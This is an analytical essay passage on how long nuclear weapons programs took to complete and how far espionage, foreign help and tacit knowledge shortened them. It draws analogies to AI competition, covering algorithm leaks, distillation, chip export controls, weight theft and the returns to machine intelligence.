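The table below dates the start of each program from full commitment, when the government decided to pay for plants that could supply a bomb. Where that date is unclear, the table uses the decision to seek a bomb or, for Pakistan, Iraq and Libya, the start of serious work on enrichment. The start dates for France, Israel, India and South Africa are approximate and come from a chronology that MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi compiled, published in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The date of Israel's first weapon comes from Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009). A dash marks a missing or unreliable date.

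| Country and start | Information at the start | Years to first fissile material | Years to first test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, December 1942 | British estimate that a bomb was possible | 2.1 | 2.5 | Tested in 1945 |
| Soviet Union, August 1945 | Stolen bomb design; Smyth Report | 3.5 | 4.0 | Tested in 1949 |
| Britain, December 1945 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 6.3 | 6.8 | Tested in 1952 |
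| China, January 1955 | Published accounts; Soviet training came later | 9.0 | 9.8 | Tested in 1964 |
| France, 1955 | Published accounts; some wartime experience of making fissile material | – | About 5 | Tested in 1960 |
| Israel, about 1957 | Published accounts; French help soon followed | – | No confirmed test | First weapon after about 10 years |
| India, about 1964 | Published accounts; foreign help uncertain | – | About 10 | Tested in 1974 |
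| South Africa, 1971 | Published accounts; foreign cooperation on nuclear power | – | No test | First weapon after about 8 years |
| Pakistan, July 1976 | Stolen centrifuge designs | About 6.5 | 21.8 | Claimed a usable bomb after 8.4 years |
| Iraq, 1982 | Published data on the American plants | None | None | War ended the program after 9 years |
| Libya, 1997 | Purchased centrifuges and drawings | None | None | Gave up after about 6 years |

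The first four programs have firm dates for both steps, and each held its test five to nine months after getting its first fissile material. Their designers started with very different information, yet all four programs spent more than four fifths of the total time getting the material.

Planning explains part of this pattern, since Britain timed its design to match its plutonium production. But none of the four countries had fissile material for years while waiting for a design.

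### Other ways to set the clock

The order in the middle of the table depends on the start date. China took six and a half years if we count from the start of construction at the Lanzhou enrichment plant in spring 1958, slightly less than Britain's 6.8. But Britain took only about five years if we also count from the start of construction there, at Windscale.

Choosing an earlier start date lengthens Britain's timeline the most. Ord grades how committed each government was, and dates moderate commitment to 1940 in Britain and 1943 in the Soviet Union. Measured from those years, the Soviet program took six years and the British program took twelve, which is longer than China's or India's.

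The choice of start date also affects whether the United States was the fastest. According to a Wilson Center profile, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery believes that every other country has taken longer than the Manhattan Project, because nuclear ideas and equipment are hard to move from one setting to another. The times in the table are consistent with that ranking, but the United States had already spent three years finding out whether a bomb was worth building. Counted from its first uranium committee in October 1939, the United States took 5.8 years to reach its first test, longer than the Soviet Union took from August 1945 or France from 1955.

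This comparison is uneven, since the Soviet Union also had a small laboratory before August 1945. But it is useful for judging how much time a country saves by knowing that a bomb is feasible. Such knowledge can save the years spent in doubt, and counting from full commitment leaves those years out.

### The skills of weapon designers

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that followers took so long because bomb designers rely on tacit knowledge, which a country without experienced designers has to develop for itself. If so, a follower should find the work about as hard as the original team did, even with good documents. A country that tries to copy a bomb should also struggle, and may end up with something different.

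In 1942, physicists badly underestimated the work needed to design and build an atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because he thought putting a bomb together would be easy once there was enough plutonium. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

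MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but said these still left out major pieces of the physics. They considered a prediction pretty good if the measured explosive power came within 25 percent of it. For the rest they relied on judgment, which new designers learned by working beside older ones. A newcomer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried and failed to write a secret textbook containing everything he knew.

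Many of these people opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress skills that only testing could teach. But staff who favored a ban did not deny that judgment mattered, and the computer specialists did not argue that their programs were enough. A bigger problem is that nearly all the designers had worked on advanced weapons, which were as small and light as possible and left little margin for error, while a first bomb can be large and leave more.

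The follower programs partly support MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. In November 1944 British planners expected a postwar atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, including those working on weapons. By early 1952 the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. Penney's team also departed from the American design in 1950 and again in 1951, but it did so because it thought an aircraft should not take off with a fully assembled bomb, not because it had tried to copy the design and failed. The Soviet copy was very close to the original. The first tests in other countries also all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as evidence against a strong version of their view.

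The American laboratory at Livermore is the best case for separating design from production. It opened in September 1952 with access to Los Alamos documents and the national stock of fissile material, but with few people who had designed a bomb. Its first two tests, in spring 1953, failed, and the first did not destroy the tower that held the bomb. Its first successful test was in March 1955. Lack of experience probably explains some of this delay, but the laboratory had also chosen to try new designs instead of repeating Los Alamos's.

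National programs cannot separate designing a bomb from making its material in this way, because each country had to do both. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the record therefore cannot show how long design takes. Since the test date usually depended on when enough material was ready, their argument probably explains more about building and running the plants than about designing the bombs, as the breakdowns at the Soviet diffusion plant suggest.

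### Computers and equipment for sale

Since 1945 much of this skill has gone into books and machines that a follower can buy. At wartime Los Alamos, a group of women spent weeks calculating the course of an implosion on mechanical calculators, each doing one kind of arithmetic. By the mid-1990s, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged, anyone could cheaply buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. Firms also sold programs derived from the laboratories' own. An ordinary laptop is now far faster than those machines. In the 1960s, the three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had already produced a credible design using published sources and much weaker computers.

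MacKenzie and Spinardi respond by citing Iraq, which bought computers, programs and specialized equipment and still had no finished design in 1991. Its designers had produced at least five versions, which the American weapon designer David Dorn called "all primitive", although each was better than the last. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a lack of skilled people. But inspectors thought highly of Iraq's physicists and engineers, and the program was in any case waiting for enriched uranium. The case therefore shows little about how much time computers can save.

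Computers have not replaced judgment in the United States either. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, managers at Livermore and Los Alamos say the arsenal's reliability ultimately rests on expert judgment, even though the laboratories have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. But these experts must vouch for aging, sophisticated weapons without testing them, which may well require more judgment than a simple first bomb does.

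A follower can also learn relevant skills from civil nuclear power or conventional weapons, or settle for a cruder bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi say in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that South Africa took such short cuts to some extent. It still needed about eight years, which suggests that a country that has to produce its own uranium cannot build even a simpler bomb quickly.

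### Foreign help in the statistics

Kroenig used data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 to test whether those that received sensitive nuclear help were more likely to get the bomb. He counts help as sensitive if another state helped design or build weapons, supplied significant amounts of weapon-grade material, or helped build a plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Help with mining, research reactors and power reactors does not count. Twelve countries received sensitive help, beginning with China in 1958.

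Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates the risk that a country without the bomb acquires it at a given time. Each characteristic of the country multiplies this risk:

*risk = baseline risk × e<sup>b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …</sup>*

Each *x* is a characteristic, such as wealth or having a military rival, and each *b* measures its effect. For sensitive help, *x* is 1 if the country has ever received it and 0 otherwise. Kroenig's main estimate of *b* for such help is 2.093, which means that help multiplies the risk by e<sup>2.093</sup>, or about 8.1, an increase of 711 percent. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programs, the increase is 338 percent. When Kroenig compared recipients only with countries that resembled them in wealth, industry and security, the increase was more than 1,200 percent.

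These figures are much less precise than they look. Only nine countries acquired the bomb in this period, and the main model has nine explanatory variables. Three of the nine, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received help. For the 18 countries with programs, Kroenig's standard error implies that help could plausibly have multiplied the risk by between 1.1 and 17. The direction of the effect is more certain, because it stayed the same when he removed each of those three countries in turn.

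Kroenig's definition of help excludes espionage and Britain's wartime partnership, so his unaided group includes the two followers that knew the most about the American bomb. His yes-or-no measure also treats very different amounts of help alike. He counts Egypt as a recipient because of French help in 1980, yet also uses it as an example of a country that failed to find a substantial supplier.

The estimated 338 percent increase in the risk of acquiring the bomb mixes two effects, because help may make a program finish sooner or allow it to finish at all. The increase therefore does not necessarily mean a shorter program, although it would cut the average wait to less than a quarter of its length if the risk stayed the same every year.

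Industrial capacity had a larger estimated effect than help. Countries that made steel and had more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity-generating capacity had about 31 times the risk of similar countries below that threshold.

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that sensitive transfers have often achieved little and sometimes slowed programs down. His main example is Khan's network. The centrifuge plans that Khan took from Urenco were incomplete and inaccurate, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler centrifuge to use them, and then had to change its plans for enrichment. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, whereas countries that developed the simpler type themselves took two years on average.

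If that comparison is fair, the stolen plans may have slowed Pakistan's program. But the countries in Kemp's average may have had better engineers or industry than Pakistan. A simple centrifuge also does less separating, so a plant needs more of them. The two-year figure covers only developing a centrifuge, and Pakistan would still have had to build a plant and run it long enough to produce weapon-grade uranium.

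Foreign help can also expose a program. Khan's customers used the same parts, so intelligence agencies knew what to look for. By 2000 American and British agencies knew that he was supplying Libya. Montgomery concludes that the spread of Khan's centrifuges slowed proliferation overall. His 2005 article *Ringing In Proliferation* similarly found that Iran, Libya and North Korea had been unable to cut their development times significantly. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, but the bomb used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges had not brought the test forward.

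Kroenig and Montgomery disagree partly because they emphasize different kinds of help. France built Israel a large reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, trained its scientists, gave it a bomb design and let Israelis watch French tests. Israel had its first weapon by 1967. Kroenig also cites a report that Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was fully working. Libya and Iran, by contrast, bought plans and parts from Khan but lacked the experience to use them.

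The countries that receive help are also not a random sample. Montgomery points out that governments often seek help because they would struggle to build a bomb themselves, which would make help look less useful than it is. But suppliers may prefer recipients that are serious about succeeding, which would make help look more useful than it is. Kroenig could match countries on wealth and rivalry, but not on how determined their leaders were.

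Studies of civil nuclear help face similar problems. According to *Supply to Deny*, many find that such help makes a country more likely to pursue weapons but overlook how suppliers have also used it to prevent proliferation. Hymans describes how this help can also backfire. Yugoslavia received generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe, but foreign ties also made it easier for its scientists to leave for better jobs abroad.

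### Priority, wealth and unfinished programs

Programs that began after 1955 either took about eight years or more or failed. H-Diplo/ISSF (2013) notes that many scholars and policymakers nonetheless assume that the bomb has become much easier to build. The record of the later programs does not mean that the technology became harder. The early programs included most of the world's leading industrial powers, while countries that started later often had less industry, fewer engineers or less money, which may have offset improvements in the technology.

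Priority is just as hard to separate from information. Hiroshima gave the Soviet leadership both proof that a bomb worked and a reason to spend heavily on one, while Britain never gave its own project the same priority. It is therefore hard to tell from comparing the two countries whether a stolen design was worth more than first-hand experience. Domestic politics also matters. Montgomery reports that non-military governments built around one leader seem to seek the bomb more often but succeed less often.

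Secrecy slows a program because the state has to hide its plants and buy through intermediaries. It also makes the dates uncertain, and every program since China's has been secret. Pakistan took 8.4 years by Khan's account and about 14 by the date that Kroenig uses for its first weapon, but almost 22 if only a test counts. Governments also often tighten sanctions and export controls after they discover foreign help, as they did after exposing Khan's network, so researchers may wrongly attribute the resulting delay to the help.

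The comparison also leaves out most of the countries that stopped early. Ord notes that Japan had about 100 researchers on its wartime project. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among the countries that explored a bomb but lacked a clear reason to continue. Of the 18 countries that Kroenig counts as having had weapons programs, no more than nine had the bomb by 2000. The average time that the finished programs took would therefore be too low as a forecast for a new one.

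Looking only at completed programs can make building a bomb seem faster than it is. Hazard models partly correct for this by treating an unfinished program as one that would have taken at least as long as it lasted. But they assume that a country's reasons for stopping had nothing to do with its progress. A failing program is easier to give up, so even these models probably underestimate how long it takes to build a bomb.

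## What has been inferred for artificial intelligence

Researchers who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to matter as much as the atomic bomb have searched nuclear history for lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do this, most of them about treaties, inspections and safety rules. The follower programs are more useful for asking how far stolen or borrowed information can help a lagging AI developer catch up. They also bear on how much a machine that reasons better than people could speed up work that needs experiments and construction.

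### Are there AI secrets worth stealing?

The leading AI systems, called models, are very large neural networks. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well on a huge body of data. Training takes a lot of computing power, or compute, on specialized chips. Better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same chips.

How much a spy could help a lagging developer depends partly on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that existing methods will produce transformative AI if developers make the networks large enough. If this is true, followers mainly lack chips and money, and there may be no AI counterpart of implosion to steal. If progress depends on a few abstract ideas instead, a spy could pass them on in a short message. Even if scaling is enough, spies might still matter, because large training runs need a lot of practical engineering.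 Soviet spies delivered about 10,000 pages, enough to describe machinery as well as principles. Spies would find it harder to steal a good researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running, though a rival company can hire the researcher.

This argument dates from 2021, and newer evidence suggests that ideas matter a good deal. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading AI company. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and outsiders had usually guessed too high. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Someone who steals an algorithm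 doesn't have to repeat the experiments that produced it, but still needs chips to train a model with it and to find the next improvement.

Anthropic treats its methods as worth protecting. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports the central one, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rivals therefore learned that such a speedup was feasible, and little else,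 much as if the United States had bombed Hiroshima but never published the Smyth Report.

### How long a lead lasts

Ord expects an AI developer's key ideas to leak roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough, even if the developer were as secure as wartime Los Alamos. He thinks rivals would be so close behind that the leader would have almost no time to spare, so some people's proposal to build more powerful AI first and work on safety just before it becomes dangerous would fail.

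The range fits the Soviet case fairly well. By Ord's dates, a summary of Britain's MAUD report reached Soviet intelligence about two months after the committee finished it. The fit is less clear for plutonium. Kurchatov learned that it should be usable in a bomb 34 months after American physicists worked this out in May 1940, or about two years after they isolated it in early 1941. Ord concedes that only the Soviets spied so successfully, perhaps because so many foreign intellectuals sympathized with communism. But money may tempt more people to steal from AI companies, because their secrets are commercially valuable and a thief in private industry usually risks less than an atomic spy did.

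But learning an idea is only part of catching up. The Soviet Union had the British findings in 1941 but did not have a bomb until 1949. Rivals would be just behind the leader only if ideas were all they lacked, and a shortage of chips might give the leader much longer. Ord's advice is still sensible, since a developer cannot know in advance how long its lead will last.

Espionage could also make AI development more dangerous, whichever side gains from it. Hatz describes a model in which technology races are particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched, and spying narrows the gap while adding to the hostility. However, the model also allows for danger when the gap is wide, because a competitor that is far behind may see cutting corners on safety as its only chance of winning. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice a dangerous system, as METR's redacted evidence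 illustrates.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

A stolen design gives people an answer they would otherwise have had to find. An AI system that reasoned much better than people could find new answers, which raises the question of how quickly it could turn them into finished projects. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this question its current name, "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. The term borrows from economics, where the marginal return to labor is what one more worker adds. For example, the marginal return to adding pilots is low in an air force that has run out of planes.

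Amodei lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent system:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and hardware arrives at their own pace
- missing data
- problems that are too chaotic for anyone to predict
- laws, habits and other human constraints
- the laws of physics

He thinks a project whose experiments have to follow one another may have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can reduce. But he expects these limits to loosen over time, because a clever system can look for ways around them, such as replacing a slow animal experiment with a laboratory test.

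Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had earlier asked a narrower question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much a machine gains by using its own intelligence to build a smarter one. Amodei expects such self-improvement to happen, but thinks other limits will make its effect on the world smaller than many people imagine.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, turn the case for low returns into an economic model. They divide production into a physical part, *P*, and an intelligence part, *I*. A simplified version of their formula for total output, *Y*, with equal weights, is:

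*Y* = (½*P*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*I*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

The number ρ determines how easily one part can replace the other. The parts are complements if ρ is negative, so production needs both, and substitutes if ρ is between 0 and 1. The table holds *P* at 1 and uses two invented values of ρ.

| Intelligence, *I* | Output if complements (ρ = −1) | Output if substitutes (ρ = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
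| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 266 |

If intelligence and physical inputs are complements, a thousand times as much intelligence does not quite double output, but if they are substitutes, output keeps growing. Kording and Marinescu assume complements in their main scenario, so the ceiling follows from that assumption. They cite evidence that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful and that each additional researcher contributes less, but this evidence covers only the human range. Their ceiling also holds physical inputs fixed, whereas a smarter system might design better machines. In March 2026, the AI researcher François Chollet suggested a different kind of ceiling. He thinks intelligence measures how efficiently a mind uses information, so a mind close to the best possible efficiency has little left to gain.

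*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues for high returns and illustrates them with the atomic bomb. If the past century had run ten times as fast, the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of fission. The paper estimates that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take about a thousand times as much research effort, and raises this to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in its conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

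The conclusion depends on the allowance for experiments and equipment, which is a guess. If physical work and intelligence were strict complements, no increase in research effort would be enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replies that some fields, such as mathematics, need few experiments, and fast progress there would raise the average rate of progress. It adds that AI researchers could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into choosing and analyzing the best experiments, and that they could master many fields at once and reuse old data or simulations.

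### What the bomb adds to the argument

The reply about averages does not help with a project like the bomb, because a follower must complete every step on its critical path. The first Hanford reactor took about 13 months to build. At ten times the speed, it would have taken about six weeks. The thought experiment shows how little time leaders would have had for decisions, whether or not builders could have worked that fast.

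RDS-1, the first Soviet atomic bomb, is the closest historical test of what would happen if an AI solved a bomb's design instantly. From late 1945, Soviet physicists had from spies the kind of design a brilliant designer might have given them on the first day. Having it probably saved them a year or two at most. People would probably also check an AI's answers, as the Soviet physicists checked what the spies sent.

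A superior intellect would not have worked only on the bomb, however. It could also have looked for better ways to produce the material, and Ord's account shows that some existed. Soviet physicists published correct results on graphite in an American journal in 1940, but scientists in the German project never noticed them. The Germans also built most of their experimental reactors with uranium in layers. They did not try a lattice, in which separate pieces of uranium sit inside the moderator, until February 1945. The physicist Leo Szilard had come up with that arrangement in July 1939 after a few days' thought.

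The most important example is the centrifuge, which turned out to be about 50 times more efficient than the other enrichment methods. Ord says the improvements missing from the wartime design were relatively minor and used existing engineering. The wartime teams had settled on a basic design too early and only adjusted its details. A better reasoner might well have seen the needed improvements in 1942.

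It is less clear how much time that would have saved. Soviet and Pakistani engineers took years to get from a working centrifuge to a full plant. A superior intellect could probably have diagnosed the faults faster, but someone would still have had to make the machines and run them. In the United States, uranium and plutonium bombs were ready at about the same time, so a good centrifuge might have saved more money than time, though it might have saved a poorer country years.

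AI might also shorten the time it takes to get a new plant working. Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge divided among many workers. A system that monitored them through cameras and sensors might combine what they know and suggest improvements. Such a system could have been more useful at Oak Ridge and the Soviet diffusion plant than a better bomb design.

### AI followers in 2026

Chinese AI companies offer a present-day comparison because they lag behind the American leaders and have fewer advanced chips. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot attracted attention with a model called Kimi K3. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports that the model approached the performance of leading American systems although Moonshot had comparatively little computing power. That would suggest good ideas can make up for much of a shortage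 of chips.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, gave another explanation. He said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, including some in Thailand, and had distilled Anthropic's model Fable. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of Nvidia disagreed. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot had outside help with both information and hardware, so K3 is not evidence that one can replace the other. If he is wrong, K3 is mainly evidence of the skill of Moonshot's engineers.

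On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Nobody outside the companies knows how much time it saves them. Reuters reported in November that an American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Soviet spies and physicists had a similar argument over RDS-1, and in both cases each side had an interest in its own version.

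The evidence that chips matter is somewhat better. Moonshot and other Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires American licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to stretch from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely.

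If that forecast is right, compute limits how fast Moonshot can release models, and losing it would halve the pace even if the company kept everything it knew. But the forecast assumes a complete cutoff, while the rule only requires licenses. Moonshot may also have reasons to exaggerate the damage or play it down. A longer gap between releases would not show how far the company had fallen behind, since each release could be a bigger improvement. Because Washington is also acting against distillation, it will be hard to tell which measure caused any delay.

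### Where the analogy fails

Stealing a model's weights has no close nuclear equivalent, as Hatz also notes. A country that steals a bomb design still has to build the bomb, but stolen weights are the finished product. Stealing a bomb is the nearest comparison, but a poor one, because a thief can copy weights at almost no cost and run as many copies as the available chips allow. The thief also skips training, the most expensive step, which takes much more computing power than running the model. A nuclear equivalent would be skipping the reactors and separation plants.

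Distillation does not fit the nuclear comparison well either. A developer can learn a good deal from a model's answers, whereas nobody could learn to make plutonium by observing explosions. A company that sells access to its model has to provide those answers, so the leader reveals useful information as part of its normal business.

Chips are a closer match for fissile material, and Hatz describes several proposals to control them on that basis. But chips give off no radiation that could reveal them, and a company can use them over the internet from another country, which no government could do with a reactor. They are easier than uranium to control at the source, however, because only a few firms make advanced chips, whereas uranium was too common for Groves to monopolize.

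It is also harder to say when an AI follower has caught up. A country has no bomb until its nuclear program succeeds, and a test gives a date for that success. AI models improve gradually and have many uses, and a company that is six months behind may still have a product that sells well.

The most serious difference is that an AI model can help build its successor, which a bomb like RDS-1 could not do. A follower that stole a model capable of AI research could run it around the clock to do that research. The follower would still need chips for experiments, but it might find ways to use them better than the model's original owner had.
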